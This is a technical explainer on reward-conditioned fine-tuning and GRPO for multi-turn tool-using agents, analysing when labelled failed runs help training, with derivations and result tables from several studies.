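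Failures can therefore help the high-token policy only because real models have limited data and use the same parameters for both tokens. The formulas for $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ show where this sharing is useful. If every action at some point in a run is equally likely to lead to success, $Q(h,a)$ equals $V(h)$ and both formulas reduce to $\pi_0$, so a failed run is as good an example of that step as a successful one. Much of an agent's work is probably close to this case, including writing calls in the right format, finding the files a task involves and reasoning about what a tool returned. If one run in ten succeeds, training on all runs gives the model ten times as many examples of these steps as training only on the successful ones.

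The choice between mv and cp is a different matter, because there the failed runs teach the wrong preference. If the model ignores the token and learns from both sets in their natural proportions, it ends up with

$$V(h)\,\pi_+(a \mid h) + (1 - V(h))\,\pi_-(a \mid h) = \pi_0(a \mid h)$$

which is the old policy. In the file example, this agent succeeds 50% of the time, compared with 82% for one trained on successes only.

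*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) compares conditioning theoretically with imitating only the best runs. The upper bound on the error of conditioning shrinks as the total number of runs grows, while the bound for imitation shrinks only with the number of runs kept. However, a conditioned policy has to represent behaviour at every level of return, which may require a larger model. Brandfonbrener and colleagues expect conditioning to do better if the poor runs still contain useful information about how to interact with the environment. This is reasonable, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because both results are only upper bounds, and the one for conditioning also grows as the target return becomes rarer in the data.

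### When the token marks the author

The derivation so far treated $\pi_0$ as a single policy. Russo notes that it also covers data from a mixture of policies, as long as the state includes the history. The formulas still hold in that case, but the token's meaning can change.

Suppose an expert wrote all the successes and a weaker model produced all the failures. The high-token policy is then the expert's policy, and the low-token policy is the weaker model's behaviour in its failed runs. Suppose also that the weaker model begins every message with a polite sentence, while the expert writes bare tool calls. In the data, a run then fails exactly when it opens with a polite sentence. By the definition of action-influence, leaving out that sentence looks like the most important decision in the run, although it has no effect on any file.

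Zhong and colleagues' data have this structure. An agent trained on such data may still perform well, since learning to imitate an expert's style also means learning some of its competence. But a difference in success rate between runs conditioned on the two tokens would show only that the model can imitate two authors, not that it has learned which of its own actions tend to succeed. Russo's guarantee is also weaker here than it sounds, because it compares the trained agent with the mixture of expert and failed runs, not with Qwen, whose own successful runs are missing from the data.

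Taking successful and failed runs from different authors also leaves a gap in the training examples. A reference solution presumably contains no wrong calls, so the high token never appears in a run where something has already gone wrong. If the agent makes a mistake at test time, its history resembles only the low-token runs, none of which recovered. If a single model had produced all the runs, some of the successful ones would include an early mistake and a later correction.

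Experiments on shopping agents show that models can learn this kind of association. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) trained models with Direct Preference Optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. The products in each pair came from two invented sources, and the better product was always the one that met the user's requirements. When one source repeatedly supplied the better product, the trained model favoured that source even between products that met the requirements equally well. A model trained on balanced data chose each source about half the time. The experiment is only an analogy because it tests a preference for sources, not a reward token, but in both cases the model learns a shortcut even though the training label is accurate.

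The simplest precaution is to take successes and failures from the same model on the same tasks. If that leaves too few successes, a developer could add expert solutions under the high-reward token and deliberately broken expert solutions under the low-reward token, so that each token covers work from both the model and the expert.

### Luck and coverage

Success depends partly on good decisions and partly on luck, and an agent can imitate only the decisions. Brandfonbrener and colleagues illustrate the problem with small examples in which an agent conditions on a target return. In one, the first action always gives a return slightly below 1, say 0.9, and the second gives 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. An agent conditioned on a return of 1 always takes the second action, because only that action has ever returned 1. Its average return is therefore 0.1, while the first action would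 have given it 0.9.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also give an example with pass-or-fail outcomes. The old policy takes a good action 10% of the time and a bad action 90% of the time. The good action succeeds in 90% of cases and the bad one in 10%, so half of all successes come from the bad action. The success-conditioned policy therefore takes each action half the time and succeeds 50% of the time, up from 18%, which is consistent with Russo's guarantee. But this is still far below the 90% the agent could reach by always taking the good action, and with only two possible outcomes, the policy can't be conditioned on anything better than success.

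A simulated file system involves little luck of this kind, but live websites, search engines and simulated users involve much more. If a run succeeds because a website happened to respond in time, training associates the high-reward token with everything the agent did in that run, including its decision not to prepare for a failed request.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that conditioning comes close to the target return under three conditions. The environment must be nearly deterministic, the target must occur in the data from every starting point, and the target must decrease by each reward as the agent collects it. The shortfall is then at most

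$$\epsilon \left( \frac{1}{\alpha} + 2 \right) H^2$$

where $\epsilon$ is the chance that a step departs from its usual result, $\alpha$ is the frequency of the target return and $H$ is the number of steps. If a task has ten steps, succeeds in 10% of the runs and has a 0.1% chance of a surprise at each step, this comes to 1.2, more than the whole range of a pass-or-fail score. The formula, which allows for a reward at every step, is more useful for showing what matters than for predicting an agent's score.

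Coverage can be a problem even in a deterministic environment. In one example, the better of two routes gives twice as much reward per step, but the old policy seldom takes the rewarded action there. Ordinary totals therefore come mostly from the worse route, and only extremely rare totals reveal the better one. The number of runs needed to beat the old policy grows as $10^{H/2}$, where $H$ is the number of steps. For 20 steps, that is ten billion runs. Agents with long tasks can have a similar shortage of successful runs. If an agent gets each of 20 necessary steps right 80% of the time, it completes only about 1% of its runs.

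A related weakness is that conditioning doesn't reliably combine the good parts of different runs, an ability reinforcement learning researchers call stitching. Suppose some runs find the right file but always edit it badly, while others start with the file already open and edit it well. Together they show how to do both steps, but no run that had to find the file succeeded. In a simple navigation task of this type, Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that a model conditioned only on its current position could often combine the two parts. A Decision Transformer failed completely because it was also conditioned on its past positions, which matched only the unsuccessful runs. This is discouraging for language model agents, which are also conditioned on their whole history, although a pretrained model may generalise better than the small networks in this test.

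Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, propose conditioning each step on the best return that any run in the data went on to earn from the current state, instead of on the target set at the start. They prove that this does at least as well as the standard method and can combine parts of different runs. On nine data sets of simulated running, hopping and walking, it raised the total score of a simple conditioned policy to 601.9, compared with 523.7 for the best of three fixed targets. With a Decision Transformer the gain was small, from 672.6 to 688.2, and a method that also estimates the value of each action scored 808.2. The new method still depends on the data's coverage. In medium-sized mazes, it scored at most 0.5, compared with at most 0.2 for the standard method.

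The repair would change very little for an agent whose runs either succeed or fail. If any successful run reached the current situation, the best recorded outcome from there is success, so the agent would get the same high token as before.

### Stricter definitions of success

Some checkers give a score between 0 and 1, so the developer has to decide which runs get the high token. Russo describes a rule that preserves the guarantee. The developer assigns the high token at random with probability equal to the score, so a run that scores 0.7 has a 70% chance of getting it. If the high token counts as 1 and the low token as 0, the label equals the score on average.

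Developers more often set a threshold and give the high token to every run above it. This replaces the true goal with a proxy. Russo shows that the gain from one action chosen under the proxy, divided by the gain from an action chosen under the faithful label, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{I_{\text{proxy}}}{I_{\text{true}}}} \times \text{correlation}$$

where the correlation is between how good each action is by the proxy and how good it is by the true score. A threshold that separates actions more sharply increases the first factor. If it also begins to favour the wrong actions, the correlation falls, and once the correlation is negative, training makes the agent worse at its real task.

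Russo illustrates this with 100 options that the old policy picks equally often. One has an average score of 0.9, and its scores are rarely far from that. The other 99 average 0.5 but tend to score close to 0 or close to 1, with slightly different spreads. If all 99 had the middle spread, the good option would pass a threshold of 0.8 92% of the time and each of the others 30%. Conditioning would then raise the good option's probability from 1% to 3.0%, compared with 1.8% under the faithful label. With a threshold of 0.99, the good option would pass only 1.5% of the time and each of the others 6.4%, so conditioning would lower the good option's probability to about 0.2%.

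The same thing can happen to an agent if a developer reserves the high token for runs that succeed quickly. Suppose half the runs check that a folder exists before moving a file, and 95% of these succeed. The other half skip the check and succeed 60% of the time, so the overall success rate is 77.5%. Conditioning on success raises this to 81%. Now suppose a run must also finish within a certain number of calls to get the high token. Every successful run that skips the check meets this limit, but only 30% of all the runs that check the folder still get the high token. The trained agent then skips the check two times out of three, and its success rate drops to 72%.

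Even a pass-or-fail checker is a proxy if it omits something the user cares about, such as the accuracy of the agent's reports. Russo's guarantee then covers only what the checker measures, and anything it omits can get worse.

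## How many failures to add, and of what quality

Labelled failures can improve an agent only through the parameters that the success and failure labels share, and the theory doesn't predict the size of the improvement. The most complete measurements come from Wang and colleagues, whose method adds to each question a sentence that asks for a correct or an incorrect solution.

### Separating the data from the label

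Wang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, an open model from Meta, on runs generated by GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 worked on school mathematics problems with a calculator and factual questions with a web search tool. In each run it alternated between written thoughts and tool calls.

One model was trained on successes alone, a second on successes plus unlabelled failures, and a third on successes and failures with labels. Comparing the first two shows what the extra runs contribute, and comparing the last two shows what the labels contribute.

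| Test | Successes only | Unlabelled failures added | Labelled failures added | Gain from data | Gain from label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four sets | 50.98 | 54.85 | 55.87 | 3.87 | 1.02 |
| HotpotQA, exact match | 27.80 | 28.80 | 29.60 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| HotpotQA, F1 | 36.45 | 40.59 | 42.50 | 4.14 | 1.91 |
| StrategyQA, accuracy | 55.40 | 62.40 | 65.80 | 7.00 | 3.40 |
| Mathematics without tools | 52.69 | 58.45 | 59.37 | 5.76 | 0.92 |

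The data accounts for more than half of the gain in every row, with about four fifths in mathematics with a calculator and about two thirds on StrategyQA.

The label's share is also small enough that chance could explain some of it. The four mathematics sets contain 4,938 problems, so the difference between two models' average scores has a standard error of about one point if their mistakes are independent. The label's gain is 1.02 points. The true standard error is probably smaller because the models answer the same problems. The exact-match and accuracy scores on the question-answering sets are all multiples of 0.2, which would fit a test of 500 questions. If the tests are that size, the label's gain is four questions on HotpotQA and 17 on StrategyQA.

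The labelled agent was ahead on all four mathematics sets and both question-answering sets. This is some evidence in its favour, although the four mathematics results come from a single pair of trained models. Without tools, it was ahead on only two of the four mathematics sets.

### Better reasoning, more tool errors

Failed runs contain more invalid tool calls than successful ones. About 4.01% of calls were invalid in the successful runs, compared with 15.33% in the mixed training set. Wang and colleagues used GSM8K, the set of school math problems from which the training runs came, to check how much the trained agents had learned to make invalid calls.

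| Training set | Accuracy | Invalid tool calls | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 35.63% | 3.58% | 3.12 |
| Unlabelled failures added | 44.43% | 10.47% | 3.92 |
| Labelled failures added | 46.93% | 7.90% | 3.71 |

The agents trained on failures made two to three times as many invalid calls as those trained on successes alone, but solved more problems. Wang and colleagues conclude that agents mainly learn better reasoning and planning between calls from failures. In one of their examples, a redwood is 200 feet tall, each 10-foot section weighs 400 pounds, and termites have eaten 30% of the wood, so the tree weighs 5,600 pounds. The agent trained on successes alone multiplied the height by 10 instead of dividing, and answered 560,000. The agent trained on unlabelled failures entered "30% of 400 pounds per foot" into the calculator and got an error message because the expression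 was invalid. The agent trained on labelled failures answered correctly.

The label removed only 2.6 points of the 6.9-point increase in invalid calls. The rest carried over to the prompt for a correct solution, presumably in the same way as the better reasoning. If the label separated successful and failed runs perfectly, an agent given that prompt would make about as many invalid calls as one trained on successes alone.

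How much harm this does depends on the task, because a coding agent that works for fifty turns has much more time to be affected by its own error messages than an agent that finishes in four. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026), a different group, inserted failed turns into agents' histories while holding the environment and the remaining number of actions fixed. Success fell by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than when they inserted neutral text of the same length.

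### The number of failures

Wang and colleagues held the number of successes at 2,000 or 5,000 and varied the number of failures from 0 to 12,000. In both cases, average accuracy in mathematics rose as they added failures, then levelled off at about 11,000. That is 5.5 failures per success with 2,000 successes and 2.2 with 5,000, so the results don't show an ideal ratio. The evidence for the plateau is weak because they had only 12,000 failures.

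It may also reflect the questions more than the failures. GPT-3.5 attempted about 7,000 problems three times each and never solved about 2,000 of them, which account for about 6,000 of the 12,000 failures. Towards the end of the range, a developer mostly adds more wrong attempts at problems already in the training set.

The number of successes made a clearer difference. With 10,000 failures from GPT-3.5, the gain over successes alone was 8.74 points for 2,000 successes and 3.25 points for 5,000. In a separate series from 5,000 successes down to 500, the gain grew as successes became scarcer. (The successes-only score with 2,000 successes was 55.90, compared with 50.98 in the main comparison. Wang and colleagues evidently used a different training set there, but they don't clearly state its size.)

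Wang and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model finds a text more predictable, on 100 held-out successful runs. For a model trained on 500 successes, perplexity fell as they added failures, then flattened well above the level of a model trained on 2,500 successes. So the model learned part of what successful runs look like from failed ones. They infer that the rest can never be learned from failures, but that is a strong conclusion to draw from one curve.

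### What a failure displaces in training

In all these comparisons, Wang and colleagues trained each model for three passes over its data in batches of 64, so models with more data also got more updates. The model trained on 2,000 successes alone got 94 updates, while the one trained on the same successes plus 10,000 failures got 563. Some of the apparent gain from failures may come from the extra updates.

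The table compares their two training plans with three alternatives. A showing means one presentation of one run to the model.

| Plan | Showings of successes | Showings of failures | Passes over the successes | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 successes, three passes | 6,000 | 0 | 3 | 94 |
| 10,000 failures added, three passes | 6,000 | 30,000 | 3 | 563 |
| Same mix, original budget | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.5 | 94 |
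| Successes only, larger budget | 36,000 | 0 | 18 | 563 |
| Five copies of each success, larger budget | 18,000 | 18,000 | 9 | 563 |

With a fixed budget, every showing of a failure takes the place of one showing of a success. If the budget is $B$ showings, with $n_s$ successes and $n_f$ failures drawn evenly, the model sees successes

$$B \cdot \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_f}$$

times in total. For a budget of 6,000 and 2,000 successes, that is 6,000 showings with no failures, 3,000 with 2,000 failures and 1,000 with 10,000 failures. At the last of these levels, half the successes never appear.

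The length of the runs also matters. If failed runs are twice as long as successful ones, a one-to-one mix gives failures two thirds of the text that counts toward the loss. A fair comparison therefore matches the amount of text as well as the number of runs. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) matched the amount of text when it compared four training sets for command-line agents, giving each 88.48 million tokens of agent text.

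No one has yet run the control with 18 passes over the 2,000 successes. A model trained that way might do worse than one trained on the mix, because it may memorise the runs. Until someone runs this control, the data effect in mathematics is an upper estimate of what the failures contribute. The label effect doesn't have this problem, because the labelled and unlabelled models had the same runs and the same number of updates.

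A much larger experiment has the same weakness. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on command-line runs generated by DeepSeek-V3.2. Trained on all 264,207 runs, unlabelled, the model scored 12.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks. Trained on only the 83,448 runs that passed their tests, it scored 5.06%. Both models trained for two passes, so the first received about 4,100 updates and the second about 1,300. But quantity can't be the whole explanation, because a model trained on only the 139,841 runs from tasks built from lists of basic skills also scored 12.4%. The filter may have lowered the score partly by removing tasks of the most useful kind.

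### Comparisons at equal size

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal-World*, compared training sets of the same size. They had 5,700 command-line runs, also from DeepSeek-V3.2, of which 2,300 were successful. A model with 8 billion parameters scored 10.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 after training on the 2,300 successes and 12.4% after training on 2,300 runs that included both successes and failures. A model with 14 billion parameters scored 15.7% and 18.0%, respectively. If the mixed set had the same proportion of successes as the full 5,700 runs, it contained only about 930, which means that the agents improved even with failures in place of nearly 1,400 successful runs.

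The authors attribute this to harder tasks and to examples of error correction in the failed runs. The explanation is plausible, but in both cases the improvement is two tasks out of 89.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* (Han, 2026) compared training coding agents on 500 successful runs with training them on 500 runs drawn at random from a pool in which 47.9% had succeeded. The model's average loss on held-out, high-quality successful runs was 0.4786 after training on successes and 0.4737 after training on the random mix, a difference well within chance. By this measure, a failed run is about as useful as a successful one. Doubling the random set to 1,000 runs lowered the loss to 0.4140.

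Han used this measure because models of this size solve only about 1% of the benchmark's tasks, too few to compare training sets by success rate. But the measure is an average over the text of a run, and successful runs in this pool have a mean length of 47,000 tokens, so one wrong decision would hardly change it. Han's result therefore supports the idea that models learn the routine parts of the work from failures, but it can't show whether they also learn to make bad decisions.

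Outside tool use, training on failures alone has worked surprisingly well. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained models separately on balanced sets of right and wrong written solutions to mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 53.51 in mathematics after training on right solutions and 53.48 after training on wrong ones. On general reasoning tests, outside the training subject, it averaged 51.44 and 66.19 respectively. However, some of the "wrong" solutions may have been sound. When Tian and colleagues had a model sort the mistakes by type, 2,599 of 3,660 fell under "evaluation system", a heading that suggests a problem with the grading more than with the reasoning.

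### Repeating successes or weighting the loss

A developer who wants many failures without drowning out the successes can show the successes more often or count the failures for less. In a weighted loss, each failure counts $w$ times as much as a success:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{\text{successes}} \log \pi_\theta(\tau) \;-\; w \sum_{\text{failures}} \log \pi_\theta(\tau)$$

Here $\log \pi_\theta(\tau)$ is the log-probability of the agent's text in run $\tau$, given its prompt and label. Ordinary SFT sets $w$ to 0. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes SFT as a loss that weights each run by its reward.

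Suppose that in the file task the successes use mv 90% of the time and the failures use it 10% of the time, with no labels. The policy that fits the data best then uses mv with probability

$$P(\text{mv}) = \frac{0.9\,n_s + 0.1\,w\,n_f}{n_s + w\,n_f}$$

With 2,000 successes and 10,000 failures at full weight, that is 23%. Reducing the weight of the failures to 0.2 raises it to 50%, and reducing it to 0.05 raises it to 74%. Using five copies of every success has the same effect on the best policy as a failure weight of 0.2, but it takes more computation per pass and makes memorisation more likely.

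If the runs are labeled and the model separates the labels perfectly, $P(\text{mv})$ after the high label is 90% whatever the weight on failures. The invalid tool calls show that real models separate the labels only partly, so the weight still matters. When there are many failures per success, a weight below 1 would be a sensible starting point, to be adjusted on held-out tasks.

Tian and colleagues made what is probably the opposite adjustment, giving more weight to examples whose loss falls slowly from one pass to the next. These tend to be the wrong solutions. Qwen2.5-7B trained this way scored 2.14% higher on average than with plain training on the same mix. Their models wrote solutions without calling tools, so the result may not carry over to agents, which also learn invalid calls from failed runs.

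### Two cases where failures hurt

In *AgentTuning*, training on unfiltered runs lowered scores on both familiar and new kinds of task. That comparison used the same 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 chat model as Wang and colleagues, who suggest that the results differ because of the quantity and quality of the failures. A stronger model generating the runs can't be the reason, since Wang and colleagues used GPT-3.5, while GPT-4 produced most of the runs in *AgentTuning*.

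The ratio of failures to successes doesn't explain the difference by itself either. The filtered set in *AgentTuning* had 1,866 runs from 35,341 instructions. If the unfiltered set had one run per instruction, it contained about 18 rejected runs for each accepted one. But Wang and colleagues used up to 20 failures per success (10,000 failures and 500 successes), and the failures still helped. Part of the difference may be that they labeled their failures, while *AgentTuning* did not.

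Failures can also do harm when they make up a much smaller share of the training data, even if they are labelled. *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* (Lan, Bai and colleagues, 2025) retested the labelling method on Llama 3 8B, with runs mostly from GPT-4 and its variants. The table gives the percentage of test tasks that each agent completed in WebShop, a simulated online shop with over a million products, and ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments.

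| Task | Successes / failures in training | Successes only | All runs, unlabelled | All runs, labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, large set | 4,106 / 7,232 | 46.4 | 37.2 | 37.2 |
| WebShop, small set | 1,045 / 1,790 | 39.6 | 39.6 | 40.4 |
| ScienceWorld | 1,489 / 631 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 54.0 |

Adding labelled failures lowered performance by 9.2 points on the large WebShop set and by 7 on ScienceWorld, where failures were less than a third of the data. Too little training can't explain the drop, because Lan and colleagues trained for six passes, which gave the agent trained on the large WebShop mix 1,063 updates and the agent trained only on its successes 385. Adding the label improved performance by at most one point over the same mix without labels. GPT-4 completed 35.6% of the WebShop tasks, and the agent trained on all of GPT-4's runs performed about as well, as the theory predicts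 for a model that ignores its label.

The two WebShop sets have nearly the same ratio of failures to successes, but adding failures did no harm in the small set and considerable harm in the large one. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that failures help most when successes are scarce. An agent trained on a thousand successes may still lack basic skills that failed runs can teach. With four thousand, it may already have those skills, in which case failures add little except examples of choosing the wrong product.

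The scarcity of successes doesn't fully explain the effect of adding unlabelled failures. ScienceWorld had fewer than 1,500 successes and lost 8 points, while mathematics had 2,000 and gained. The type of mistake may also matter, though none of these studies tested this directly. In a long calculation, much of the reasoning can be right even when the answer is wrong, whereas a shopping run often fails at the one choice the task is about.

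### What makes a failure worth adding

Wang and colleagues tested quality by replacing GPT-3.5's failures with 10,000 failures from a fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B. All the runs had labels.

| Successes | No failures | Failures from LLaMA-2-7B | Failures from GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 55.90 | 52.74 | 64.64 |
| 5,000 | 64.17 | 57.97 | 67.42 |

Adding the weaker model's failures lowered the average in both cases, despite the additional updates. These failures should also have been easy to tell apart from the successes, all of which GPT-3.5 wrote. If the label kept the two sets fully separate, the failures would have been harmless, so this is further evidence that it separates them only partly.

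This result should concern anyone who plans to label an agent's own failed runs, because LLaMA-2-7B was the model being trained. Zhong and colleagues also take the failures in their one-to-one mix from a 7-billion-parameter model. However, the replacement probably changed more than which model produced the failures. A weaker model fails on easier questions, so its failures may contain less sound reasoning and cover fewer of the hard problems.

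A stronger model does not always produce better runs for training. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on successful command-line runs that several models had produced on the same tasks. The strongest of these was Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 69.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 39.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. But a 32-billion-parameter student reached 15.4% when trained on Claude's runs and 20.6% when trained on DeepSeek's. Yang and colleagues think this is because DeepSeek more often looks at a file or folder before changing it, which gives the student a procedure to copy.

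They then trained students only on 2,500 failed DeepSeek runs. The 32-billion-parameter student scored 16.1%, slightly more than after training on 8,100 successful Claude runs. The 8-billion-parameter student scored 3.5%, compared with 10.5% after training on 8,100 successful DeepSeek runs and about 2.5% without such training. Evidently the larger student could learn from the sound parts of a failed run, but the smaller one hardly could. Because the failed set was also much smaller, these scores understate how much each failed run contributes compared with a successful one.

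Several developers now select runs by how the agent worked as well as by whether it succeeded. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) admits a failed run only if it shows useful diagnosis or recovery, whereas *Terminal-World* keeps all failures. *Scaling Agentic Data* also rejects runs dominated by repeated ineffective actions and successes that relied on leaked answers. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026), which trains agents to fine-tune other models, selecting runs by behaviour alone gave an overall score of 30.66, compared with 26.13 for outcome alone. However, the outcome filter improved results in eight of twelve settings and the behaviour filter in seven.

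A failure that leads to a correction may be especially useful. On interactive physics puzzles, *ICPRL* (2026) compared training on runs that succeeded at the first attempt with training on an equal number of runs that needed several attempts, typically five to ten. The models trained on first-attempt successes started out strong, but those trained on multi-attempt runs improved faster and finished ahead. Multi-attempt runs count as successes in this report, so a developer can use them without adding any failure trajectories.

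Models also seem to learn more from near misses than from gross errors. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, trained a separate model on wrong answers to multiple-choice questions and then favoured answers to which this model assigned low probability. Plausible wrong answers to the same question helped most, and answers to unrelated questions helped least. The comparison is loose because their method uses wrong answers as a contrast, whereas reward-conditioned fine-tuning trains the model to imitate them.

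### One grade of failure or two

If near misses are the better failures, it makes sense to give them their own label. Wang and colleagues tried this on HotpotQA with 500 successes, dividing the failures at an F1 score of 0.4. They had already removed runs that gave no answer or whose answer shared no words with the recorded answer. Performance began to drop at 1,000 failures with a single failure label, but with two labels it was still improving at that point and was the best of all the versions they tested.

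This suggests that the useful number of failures depends on how finely the labels describe them, but the evidence comes from one data set and two failure counts, 500 and 1,000.

### Retests on newer models

LLaMA 2 and the version of GPT-3.5 that generated the runs both date from 2023. Wang and colleagues repeated the mathematics experiment on other models, but they only compared training on successes alone with training that added labelled failures, so these results can't separate the effect of the labels from that of the extra data. Adding labelled failures raised the score by 17.15 points for Llama 3 8B and 1.96 for Qwen2.5-3B. Llama 3's baseline of 42.55 is suspiciously low, since the older LLaMA 2 scored 50.98 after the same kind of training. Qwen2.5 already scored 77.86 with successes alone, so it had less room to improve.

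In the same comparison on ToolBench, a benchmark with a wide range of real software tools, the average pass rate rose from 34.13% to 37.27%. However, it fell in two of the six categories, and a rise of 15.3 points in one category accounts for most of the improvement. GPT-4 supplied the success labels and a language model also judged the final answers, so the labels and judgments are less reliable than those from a program that checks the result.

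The 2026 experiments on command-line and coding agents use newer models, and two of them use training sets of equal size, but they add the failures without labels. The retest by Lan and colleagues labels the failures and compares the results fairly with the unlabelled mix, but it uses a model from 2024. None of these studies varies the number of labelled failures for a recent tool-using model while holding the number of updates fixed.

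## Reward tokens in multi-turn tool calling, with reinforcement learning added

Reward-conditioned fine-tuning uses a fixed collection of runs, whereas in reinforcement learning the agent produces new runs throughout training and the model changes according to their rewards. In RC-GRPO, Zhong and colleagues applied reinforcement learning after reward-conditioned fine-tuning and kept the reward tokens in the prompts. Qwen2.5-7B's score on their test tasks rose from 11% to 85%, higher than that of every commercial model they tried. Wang and colleagues and Lan and colleagues measured far smaller gains with labels alone, so it matters how much of this gain comes from the tokens.

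### How GRPO learns from a group of runs

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) compares several runs on the same task. The current model attempts the task $G$ times, the checker gives each run $\tau_j$ a reward, and each run then gets an advantage

$$A_j = \frac{R(\tau_j) - \mu_g}{\sigma_g + \epsilon_{\text{stab}}}$$

where $\mu_g$ and $\sigma_g$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and $\epsilon_{\text{stab}}$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Leaving aside some limits on the size of the change, the model's parameters move in the direction

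$$\frac{1}{G} \sum_{j=1}^{G} A_j \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{t,j} \mid h_{t,j})$$

The reinforcement learning update raises the probability of every action in a run if the run's advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. Reward-conditioned fine-tuning never directly lowers an action's probability.

Suppose the agent attempts the file task five times, using mv in two runs and cp in three. The mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so the mv runs each get an advantage of 1.22 and the cp runs each get −0.82. In general, with $k$ successes in a group of $G$ runs, each success gets $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ and each failure gets $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$. For groups of five, the size Zhong and colleagues used, the values are as follows.

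| Successes | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 2.00 | −0.50 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 1.22 | −0.82 | 2.04 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.82 | −1.22 | 2.04 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.50 | −2.00 | 2.50 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

If all five runs succeed or all five fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. In a group of five failures, one run may have been a single call short of finishing and another may have gone wrong at the first step, but the checker gave both the same score.

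Nearly uniform groups also cause problems. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows that when only one run succeeds, the update is noisy because it estimates what a successful run looks like from a single trajectory. According to *RAGEN-2* (2026), dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies this noise. But the division also lets tasks of very different difficulty contribute. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) reports that the signal from raw rewards grows with $s(1-s)$, where $s$ is the success rate, while the signal after normalisation grows with the square root of $s(1-s)$, which falls off more slowly as $s$ approaches 0 or 1.

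Uniform groups are common in tool use. In *Divergent Paths* (2026), Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking made ten attempts at each of 400 multi-turn tasks from BFCL, the benchmark that Zhong and colleagues used. All ten attempts had the same outcome on 200 of the tasks. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) reports a similar figure for τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. With a pass-or-fail reward, an average of only 65% of training groups had mixed rewards.

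Zhong and colleagues argue that SFT makes this worse. A model trained only on reference solutions may become so sure of them that it produces the same run every time. If its loss at each step of the reference solution is at most $\epsilon_{\text{sft}}$, the chance that all $G$ runs of $T$ steps follow that solution exactly is at least

$$e^{-G\,T\,\epsilon_{\text{sft}}}$$

With a loss of 0.01 per step, ten steps and five runs, that is 61%. The argument is sound, but it covers only tasks that the model always solves. Groups in which every run fails are just as uninformative.

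### A token for each run

RC-GRPO's second stage tries to restore the variation in rewards. Before each run, the training program adds the high token to the prompt with probability $p$, and the low token otherwise. A group might then contain three runs with the high token and two with the low one. If the model has learned to fail more often after the low token, the rewards will differ even on a task that it always solves after the high token.

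Zhong and colleagues set $p$ to 0.5 because their fine-tuning data had equal numbers of successes and failures. At that value, one group in 16 still gets the same token all five times. Their ablations switch the tokens on and off but don't vary $p$.

The checker scores every run the same way, whatever its token. A low-token run therefore gets a positive advantage if it completes the task and a negative one if it fails, even though the low token is meant to signal failure. Reinforcement learning thus teaches the model to succeed after the low token as well, which gradually removes the difference in behavior between tokens that the method relies on. A penalty for moving away from the first-stage model slows this.

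### The five configurations

Zhong and colleagues combined two options for the first training stage with two for the second, and also tested each model without training. The table gives the number of test tasks solved, out of 80, and the success rate with one standard error.

| First stage | Second stage | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 9 (11.25% ± 3.5) | 0 (0%) |
| SFT | GRPO | 39 (48.75% ± 5.6) | 28 (35.00% ± 5.3) |
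| SFT | RC-GRPO | 37 (46.25% ± 5.6) | 28 (35.00% ± 5.3) |
| Reward-conditioned | GRPO | 59 (73.75% ± 4.9) | 37 (46.25% ± 5.6) |
| Reward-conditioned | RC-GRPO | 68 (85.00% ± 4.0) | 39 (48.75% ± 5.6) |

The standard errors are $\sqrt{s(1-s)/80}$ for a success rate $s$. This gives zero for the untrained LLaMA, which solved none of the 80 tasks, but a model with a true success rate of 3.7% would also solve none about one time in 20.

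Most of the gain comes with the reward-conditioned first stage. With plain GRPO as the second stage, replacing SFT with reward-conditioned fine-tuning raises Qwen from 48.75% to 73.75%. Adding reward tokens to reinforcement learning then raises it to 85.00%. The first stage therefore accounts for 25 of the 36.25 points gained (69%) for Qwen, and 11.25 of 13.75 points (82%) for LLaMA.

Adding reward tokens to reinforcement learning does not help a model that began with SFT. With the tokens, Qwen solves two fewer tasks and LLaMA solves the same number. This is to be expected because these models never learned what the tokens mean. Zhong and colleagues conclude that RC-GRPO needs the conditioned first stage, and their results support this.

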